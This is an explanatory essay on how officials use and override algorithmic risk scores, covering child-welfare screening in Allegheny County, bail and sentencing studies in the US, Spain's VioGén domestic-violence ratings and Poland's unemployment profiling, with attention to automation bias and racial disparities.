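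The workers could do this because they had information that the faulty score left out. They had heard what the caller said, and they could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault sooner. It might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the files, causing them to miss more errors.

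The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), returned to the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and counted only 41 reports with a mistaken "mandatory" label. With so few cases, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be chance. Staff also seem to have investigated those 41 families more often than similar families without the label, and the visits seem to have led to services less often. That would be automation bias, but the estimates did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set.

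The difference may be because a worker who distrusts a low score can recommend a visit as usual, while one who distrusts the label needs a supervisor's approval. If so, requiring approval for overrides made staff worse at correcting the errors that cause needless investigations.

The fault was also more likely to affect some kinds of families than others, and Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce it to find out exactly which. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than their corrected scores suggest. The study is good evidence that workers did not follow the screen blindly, but it cannot show precisely how often they catch errors.

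Workers hired after the tool arrived may also catch fewer bad scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that decisions by less-experienced workers matched the scores more closely than decisions by senior staff who had made them before the tool arrived. The newcomers may be right to rely on the scores. But if people learn to spot bad scores by working without them, an agency with high staff turnover will lose that ability within a few years unless it trains people to read the records.

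### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

About half of the reports that Allegheny's screeners have discretion over involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that this gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool. Among the reports with the highest scores, it narrowed by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

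The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent, again mostly among high-risk cases. For this estimate, the researchers used the mandatory abuse investigations, in which the tool plays no part, as a comparison group. This makes the design stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimate for investigations is more precise but has no such comparison group, because the county investigates every abuse report.

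Before the tool, screeners were more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same score. The high-risk protocol could narrow that gap because it gives both families the same default. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that the county closed without a visit and that were followed within six months by a child entering foster care. After the county adopted the tool, the rate of such cases fell by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. They infer that the tool added white families in particular to the pool of investigations. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed at least partly because the county visited more high-risk white families, which people who think the county already investigates too many families would not consider an improvement.

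The effect also lasted longer where there was a default. Across all reports, the racial gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but among the highest-risk reports the reduction persisted. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effect of a score faded in a county that gave it to staff only as information. The effect of a default may last longer because it doesn't depend on staff continuing to pay attention.

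Two of this favorable study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool. They disclose that the county contracted them to build it, that they still work with the county, and that they have interests in a data consulting company. These ties are a reason to look at other studies too, though they don't make the results wrong. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data.

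Studies differ on whether the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, found a gap of about 9 points both before and after. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the adjusted gap narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points, but the unadjusted gap grew from about 7 points to about 13. One reason may be that the county had started to investigate most new reports about families with open cases, instead of closing those reports. Another is that the adjustment compares children in the same score category, so the adjusted gap can narrow when staff treat equal scores more equally, even while a larger share of Black children have high scores. The evidence for a narrower gap is therefore stronger among families with similar scores than overall.

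Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* summarizes the research and credits the tool with cutting the gap in investigations by 83 percent for the highest-risk reports. The corresponding figure in the 2026 paper is 65 percent.

### The algorithm alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used past reports to examine what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone, without staff. The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 9 points when workers made the decisions.

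Cheng and colleagues also watched the screeners at work and interviewed them. The tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but the workers were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, and they adjusted for factors they thought the score exaggerated. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, quotes a worker explaining that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

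County staff objected to the study's data, partly because one type of identification number sometimes covered more than one child. The researchers reran their analysis with the county's preferred steps in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own method and found a disparity of 15 points for the algorithm alone and 9 with workers, a smaller difference. Workers reduced the disparity in both teams' analyses, but the size of the reduction depends on how researchers turn scores into hypothetical decisions.

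Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to run without human supervision. They compare the tool with the staff who worked without it, which is the right test of whether the county should have adopted it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged the difference, and chose a hypothetical policy because critics fear that a county short of money might one day automate these decisions. Both findings can be true, since the gap may be smaller when workers use the tool than when either workers or the tool decide alone. Cheng's comparison is also closer to practice than "theoretical" implies, because the harder it is to override the high-risk protocol, the closer the county comes to following the algorithm alone for a quarter of the children in discretionary reports.

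### Who chose what the score would mean?

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the tool's developers made policy when they believed they were making technical choices. In a footnote, the developers had described one cutoff for deciding which facts the model would use as "rather arbitrary". Choices like that can help determine whether a parent's diagnosis or past use of benefits makes an investigation more likely, and no elected body debated them.

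The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none when they published. The county's replies below therefore come from its general statements and policies.

One of the auditors' objections is to scoring a whole household by its highest-scoring child. They imagine a household with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, whose score is low, but the teenager's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. In the county's records from 2010 to 2014, that protocol would have covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others, and differences in the number of children do not account for the gap. The county says staff must assess every child in a report, which was its policy before the tool existed. That policy explains why the tool scores the siblings, but not why the screener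 sees only the highest score when the screen could show all three.

The auditors also object to the kinds of records the tool uses, including those from juvenile probation and public mental health services. They found that a mental health record for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to 3 points when people's records otherwise matched. A family that pays for private treatment does not appear in the public mental health records. The county said it aimed to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", and it defends the tool as more accurate than the old process.

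Accuracy is a weak reason to keep the juvenile probation records. When the auditors rebuilt the model without them, the share of cases in which it ranked a child who was later removed above one who was not fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. Leaving out the records also would not solve racial disparity. In reports involving five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. That gap of about 17 points fell only to about 16 when the auditors removed every fact about whether something had ever happened to a person, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail. The auditors used an earlier version of the model and mostly old data, so the exact figures may not hold for the current version.

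Families' more basic complaint is that they can't do anything about a score. Many don't know that the county uses one, and those who do have no clear way to challenge it. A parent can't change the history it draws on, such as a night in jail or a year on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Families may not be able to opt out of the database either. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) does cite research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. But Oregon stopped using a similar tool because of concern about its effect on Black families.

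The county replies in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. It also points to community engagement before the launch and an outside ethical review, which approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than what came before. Human judgment is a safeguard, as the display fault showed, but it doesn't give families a way to challenge a score. Staff do not see which facts raised the score, so a supervisor who suspects that an old jail record raised it has to guess.

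The same county page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home. A supervisor who takes the county's description literally may hesitate to override a score of 19, although even among children with the top score, fewer than half are later removed.

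## Whether overruling the algorithm improves decisions: bail and sentencing

Agencies often defend risk scores by pointing out that officials can overrule them. Green objects that policies that rely on this assume, mostly without evidence, that people can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Sometimes they can, as the Allegheny screeners showed when a display fault gave them bad scores. But officials can also introduce errors by overruling correct recommendations.

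American bail courts offer some of the best evidence on whether overruling an algorithm improves decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. The judge may set money bail, a deposit that the defendant loses by breaking the conditions, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. A pretrial risk assessment estimates the chance that a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. It does not measure guilt. Most of the tools in this section are simple formulas that add up points for things like age and past convictions.

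### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15 percent) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, and nine of those 70 are among the 12 who failed. The judge detained the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (11 percent), if all 10 would have appeared in court and avoided arrest, to 19 in 80 (24 percent), if none would have. The judge did worse than the algorithm in the first case and much better in the second.

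Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also gives judges very lopsided evidence about their overrides. Releasing someone against the algorithm's advice can publicly prove to be a mistake, but if a judge detains someone who would have been harmless, nobody finds out.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the most and least favorable assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

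To narrow that range, the researchers used the fact that the court's shift schedule assigns judges to cases almost at random, so judges on similar shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how low-scoring defendants behave in general, including those a stricter judge would have detained. Where no judge releases everyone below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this at each score cutoff to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had made the decisions.

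A judge may also overrule the algorithm out of a general preference for releasing more or fewer people, which has nothing to do with skill. So the researchers hold the release rate fixed, comparing a judge who releases 85 percent of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. If the judge agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier and differs only on how many to release, the two misconduct rates will be the same. If the judge's rate is higher, the judge is worse than the algorithm at picking whom to release.

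### Nine in ten judges did worse

The data cover about 38,000 cases from 2016 to 2020. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 90 percent estimate is fairly solid, with a margin of error that reaches down to about 78 percent. The 69 percent estimate is much less certain, and the true share could be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90 percent figure and the conclusion that most overrides were no better than random.

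On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people. That is about 300 incidents a year in this one city.

The researchers also estimate that releasing every defendant would lower the misconduct rate. The rate was 15.9 percent among the 83 percent of defendants who were free before trial, and the estimate for all defendants is 14.7 percent. The judges were apparently detaining people who were slightly safer than those they released. But these rates are per person released, and releasing everyone would not reduce the total number of people who commit misconduct. That number is about 13 per 100 defendants under the judges' decisions and would be about 15 if everyone were released.

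The main finding held up in several checks, including other ways of drawing the line and other definitions of misconduct. Judges did slightly worse against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, with 95 percent performing below it.

How far this applies elsewhere depends on what information the judges had. In this city they usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing took less than five minutes by video link, the prosecutor almost never came, and the public defender said little. The judges had the algorithm's inputs plus a few other details, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charge. A judge who hears a proper argument from a defense lawyer might have better reasons to disagree with the algorithm.

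### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, probably not by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between judges' performance in the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for noise.

A court could not easily have picked these judges from their résumés. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that one could well look important by chance.

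The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts in the formula. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the formula left out. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They were easier on people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered things like drug treatment or supervision.

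A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

The weaker judges also overreacted after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Even so, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely moved. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. An algorithm doesn't have this problem, and it is hard to see how overrides made this way protect anyone.

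### Kentucky's recommendations and who benefited

Kentucky had tried a statewide version of the idea earlier. A law that took effect in June 2011 made judges consider a defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges could still set it. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million cases and found that bail-setting changed a good deal but releases rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. The changes wore off as judges went back to their old habits.

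Most Kentucky judges already had the risk levels before the law, so the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of a score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to forgo money bail in cases near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points in misdemeanor cases with no risk factors, where judges could have learned little from the risk level.

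Albright's explanation is that when a defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation shares the blame with the legislature that wrote it, while a judge who overruled it takes all the blame. Nobody observed the judges' motives, but the explanation fits *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which describes bureaucratic, legal and political pressures affecting how judges weigh scores. If Albright is right, a low override rate may partly reflect judges' caution about their careers.

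An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that the recommendations widened a racial gap. Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. A gap can open this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so a court that checks its judges one at a time could miss it.

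This finding is less secure than the main one, and it does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 version. Stevenson looked at detention instead of bail-setting and found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for differing regional trends.

### Dane County: an experiment with half the hearings

The cleanest test comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court provided the Public Safety Assessment at a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The assessment is a points formula based on age, current charges and criminal record. It scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, flags a raised risk of violence, and contributes to a recommendation for or against cash bail.

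Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent were released without paying bail when the court had the assessment, compared with 58 percent when it did not. The rate of new crime was about the same with the assessment (28 percent) as without it (27 percent), as were missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

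The researchers offer two explanations, which they call guesses. The scores may have done a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in this county, or bail may hardly affect behavior. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, neither following the algorithm nor overruling it could have prevented much misconduct. The Colorado child-protection trial raised the same issue, since predicting harm helps only if the official can do something about it.

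Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data from the same experiment, covering 1,891 first arrests, or about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. They measured how often the judge decided correctly, counting cash bail as correct if the person would otherwise have been arrested again. Giving the judge the assessment did not significantly change how often the decisions were correct. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, because many more people would have been given cash bail unnecessarily. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

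This finding can be consistent with Angelova and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm detain only as many people as the judge did, so they tested how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them, including a cutoff for cash bail that was stricter than the judge's. Only about a quarter of the cases led to a new arrest, so a strict cutoff produces many false positives even when the ranking is good, and in Dane County the ranking may not have been good. An official who is worse than the algorithm at telling who is riskier can therefore still be right to overrule a recommendation based on a badly set cutoff.

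The risk cutoff for setting bail depends on how bad we consider each kind of error. Suppose needless bail is *v* times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. If *p* is the chance of a new arrest, releasing the person has an expected harm of *p*, and bail has an expected harm of *v*(1 − *p*). Bail is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *v*/(1 + *v*). This cutoff is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad and 20 percent if needless bail is a quarter as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were clearly preferable to the recommendations when *v* was 1.78 or more. Below that, the results were inconclusive, and the recommendations were not clearly better at any value they tried.

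This method favors bail because it counts bail as correct even when the person would have committed the crime anyway. If the 5 percent estimate is about right, that happens most of the time.

Trials like this one also have a general problem, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) works out mathematically. A judge's response to a score may depend on how many cases come with one and how often the scores have seemed wrong. A judge who sees scores in half of all hearings may treat them differently from one who sees them in every hearing.

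### When an apparent error is mercy

Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had one lawful aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing judges have several aims, and may consider how much punishment an offender deserves as well as the chance of another crime. These two considerations often conflict when it comes to age. Young people reoffend more, which raises their risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

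In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help steer the lower-risk ones away from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

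A hypothetical example shows how this changes the assessment of an override. Two men are convicted of the same theft. Danny is 19 and has a 40 percent chance of reoffending within a year if he stays out of prison. Carl is 45 and has a 25 percent chance. The judge has one place in a treatment program and must send the other man to prison. The algorithm recommends Carl for the program, but the judge picks Danny. In 100 such cases, the judge's choice would lead to about 15 more people reoffending that year than the algorithm's recommendation.

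The override is a mistake if preventing crime is the only aim. But if the law also lets judges spare the young, the judge may know that Danny is the greater risk and still think it worth keeping 100 teenagers out of prison instead of 100 middle-aged men. People can object to that choice, but the reoffending figures alone don't show that the judge misjudged anyone's risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overstated judges' prediction errors for this reason. In a study of New York City bail decisions, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) likewise counts a decision as a prediction mistake only if the judge misestimated the risk, not if the judge had different preferences about who should face bail.

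Researchers can check whether mercy explains a judge's decisions by comparing defendants of the same age. If a judge spares the 19-year-olds who are most likely to reoffend and imprisons safer ones for the same crime, leniency toward youth can't explain the difference. Angelova and colleagues ran this kind of check on bail decisions, grouping defendants by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Some of them may have been pursuing aims that the law rules out, but they did badly by the standard the law sets.

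### When people and AI do better together

People often fail to improve on an algorithm, as bail judges do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while those that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains.

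Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, and adding people tended to hurt where the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments tested volunteers at a screen, with little at stake and AI systems that are now old, so the average results don't transfer directly to a court. If an agency now relies on unaided officials and cannot lawfully automate, the combination of human and algorithm only needs to beat the officials alone, even if the algorithm alone would do better. Complementarity matters most when the agency claims that human review improves the algorithm's decisions.

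### What an override rule should ask for

An obvious first step is for courts to record why judges overrule the algorithm. Of the reasons "younger than the score allows for" and "starts drug treatment on Monday", only the second is a claim about risk that later outcomes can test. Judges need to write their reasons when they make the decision, because almost anyone can think of a good one afterward. But Kentucky's experience suggests that judges respond to how open to criticism a decision leaves them, so a court that requires reasons only for departures will probably get fewer departures, including good ones. It could also require written reasons in a random sample of cases where the judge followed the algorithm.

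Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, so that judges learn which facts matter. The same judges cut their release rates after one alarming case, so this feedback alone might make them harsher without making them more accurate. It would be safer to tell them about the successes too, and to compare the misconduct rate among defendants each judge releases with the algorithm's at the same release rate. The researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify which judges decide well, so a court could use such figures for training but not fairly for discipline.

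Courts could also limit overrides to cases where the judge has information the model lacks. This fits the evidence on the better judges, but the weaker judges also had such information, and using it made their decisions worse. Under this rule, a judge could still override the model because of a missing phone number. The rule would have to name the kinds of facts that justify an override, based on how past overrides turned out. Once a court had identified those facts, it might do better to add them to the formula. The mid-Atlantic city already let its pretrial officers recommend overrides in specified situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

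Another option is to leave out the recommendation when it is unlikely to help. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a theoretical model to show that people can respond too strongly to a recommendation because they dislike going against it, and that withholding some recommendations can then improve decisions. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to show the assessment only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. This would have produced only about one more correct decision in every 100 cases.

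Any limit on overrides suits bail better than sentencing. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may have no information beyond the model's inputs, so a rule that allowed overrides only for new information would forbid leniency that the law allows.

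## Officials who rarely depart from the score: police and employment offices

The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied mostly made worse decisions when they overruled their algorithm. Other officials rarely overrule theirs. Spanish police accept about 95 percent of the ratings that a program called VioGén gives to victims of domestic violence. Clerks in Polish employment offices accepted more than 99 percent of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. In both countries the rules left the decision to a person, but critics say the score determined the outcome in practice. They may be right, though high acceptance rates alone are not enough to show this.

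### How Spanish police use VioGén

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in an on-screen questionnaire. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation, describes a version with 35 yes-or-no questions, including whether the man had used a weapon, whether he abused drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman had recently told him she wanted to leave. The software gives some answers more weight than others and turns them into a risk level.

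Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the current rules. The system uses a fixed formula with no machine learning, and its cutoffs don't change as new cases come in. An officer, never the victim, fills in the form and should check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives. The officer must complete a rating before the victim leaves the station, and can revise the form for up to 72 hours. The rating determines what the police have to do.

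| Risk level | Main police measures | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mostly follow-up calls and safety advice | Within 90 days, or 60 if a court order is in force |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home and work, and checks that the man is obeying any court order | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
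| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, and intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Police can also close a case rated low-risk, ending all contact with the woman, if no court order is in force and the officer sees no prospect of another attack.

Under the protocol, officers make the final decision, but they can only raise the risk level, not lower it. They may raise it if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. The reason for this rule is that an unnecessary patrol wastes some police time, while a missing one may lead to a death. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment in which a national court, the Audiencia Nacional, held the ministry responsible for failing to protect a woman properly. The software had rated her risk as low, and officers had lowered it further, to "not appreciated", then the bottom level, without making further inquiries.

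### Deaths after low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The police had not interviewed her neighbors or the staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

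The Star reports that between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose the women's ratings, but the reporters found ratings for 98 of them in published judicial reviews. The software had rated 55 of the 98 "negligible" or "low", the two lowest levels at the time.

About 83 percent of the women with active cases were in the two levels below medium, so if the ratings carried no information, roughly 81 of the 98 killings would have been there. On these figures, a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. The calculation is rough because the killings and the caseload come from different years. It may well understate how good the ratings are, because police gave the higher-rated women more protection. A formula can rank women fairly well and still leave most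 of the deaths among those it rates as low risk, because so many women are in that group.

The ministry similarly argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and says that only about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed after an assessment. It also objects to judging VioGén by the ratings of women who died, because some were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others by a different partner. It credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent.

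The rarity argument is sound, but the fall in repeat attacks is weak evidence. It comes from a before-and-after comparison over 17 years, during which Spain changed much else about how it handles this violence. If more women now report after a first, less serious incident, the share of repeat attacks would fall without anyone being safer.

VioGén's measured accuracy is decent. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2017 study by Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, and his team. If one woman is attacked again and another isn't, a model with the accuracy they found would rate the first as higher risk about 66 to 80 percent of the time, a range that includes the Colorado child-protection model's 76 percent. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, called VioGén "among the best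 things available". He later told the Times that its effectiveness remains unclear, which is consistent with his praise because a good forecast helps only if the police do something useful with it.

### Why an officer might accept a bad rating

An officer can correct a rating only with information that the form left out, and the officer who filled in the form may have none. One woman told the Times that she kept getting low ratings because she was ashamed and afraid to tell the police everything, and knew some of them personally. Her rating rose to extreme with the help of a specialist lawyer. Nothing suggests that the earlier ratings were miscalculated, but her answers were incomplete, and an officer who trusted them had no reason to overrule the result.

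Finding out more takes time that many officers don't have. A police union says one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims in some places. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) says few officers had training in this kind of violence and some relied on the software blindly. Officers themselves say the software helps. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* quotes Isabel Espejo, who heads the Málaga police unit that handles these cases. Her officers receive about ten reports a day, and she says the system lets them follow each victim's case very precisely.

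Other officials then rely on the same rating. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing her "negligible" risk rating and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Judges are supposed to check the police independently, but they don't if they treat the police rating as separate evidence. The Star attributes the negligible rating to VioGén. Her family won a case against the state in 2020, so this may be the judgment Del Pozo Pérez describes, in which officers had lowered the software's rating themselves. If so, this notorious failure of the algorithm was partly the fault of officers who wrongly overrode it.

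### Changes to VioGén since 2024

A new version of the system, VioGén-2, was launched in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial, 2025). The new protocol followed in mid-2025 and abolished the "not appreciated" level, partly because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks. Victims' groups had long argued that even "low" makes no sense, because an abuser may take a report to the police as a challenge. "Low" now more accurately describes the risk that an average woman in the system faces. The change should also make it harder for a judge to read a rating as proof that there is no danger, though it does not by itself send anyone to the woman's home.

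The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police must also enter more information about each victim. On December 1, 2026, Spain's acting interior minister announced another revision, a new assessment that covers digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry has been studying dozens of killings and attempted killings to choose the new risk factors, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The next government will have to put them into effect.

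These changes may improve the ratings, but they don't test how well officers catch ratings that are still wrong. The workload is also growing, with 111,166 active and supervised cases by September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). When the software rates a case as potentially lethal, it recommends that the court order a further assessment, which could serve as a second opinion. But the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not exist yet (Bolaños, 2026, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*). The specialist prosecutor Bolaños interviewed still called VioGén-2 a good tool.

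Outsiders have had little chance to check VioGén. Eticas (2024), a group that audits algorithms, says it offered to audit the system internally but no such audit took place, so it worked from outside with a foundation for survivors. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical faults in both versions.

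### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 Poland began sorting everyone who registered as unemployed into three profiles. The software scored 24 items, including age, education, disability, time out of work and answers to an interview about looking for a job. People in Profile I supposedly needed little help. People in Profile II were eligible for most of the training and subsidized work on offer. People in Profile III, whom the score placed furthest from a job, were excluded from most of that help.

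Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks cited a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

These reasons are more revealing than the percentage. A clerk who is short of time or afraid of a supervisor will accept a wrong profile as readily as a right one. Trusting the software would be reasonable if somebody had shown that the profiles were accurate. Clerks can't find this out for themselves, because someone they wrongly put in Profile III doesn't get the training that might have proved the profile wrong.

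Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the profiling used. The ruling concerned the legal basis for the data, so it did not settle whether the clerks' review was useful. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

### What a low override rate leaves open

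Officials should accept a good score most of the time. If 94 percent of ratings are right, a perfect reviewer would change only 6 percent of them. The invented figures below describe two police stations that each handle 1,000 cases and raise the same number of ratings.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings that officers raised | 50 | 50 |
| Ratings that were too low | 60 | 60 |
| Ratings that were too low and that officers raised | 45 | 3 |

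Both stations accept 95 percent of ratings. Station A catches three-quarters of the ratings that are too low. Station B catches one in twenty, the share its officers would catch by picking cases at random.

Agreement is also high by chance when most cases fall in one category. Suppose the software rates 85 percent of women as low risk, and an officer who has not seen the ratings also labels 85 percent as low risk, but at random. The two will agree on whether a case is low risk about 75 percent of the time. In Spain, the rule against lowering a rating raises acceptance further, because officers must keep ratings they think are too high.

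An override rate can also miss discretion that officials use before the score is calculated. A police officer who thinks a woman is in danger might answer yes to a borderline question about jealousy, then accept the resulting higher rating.

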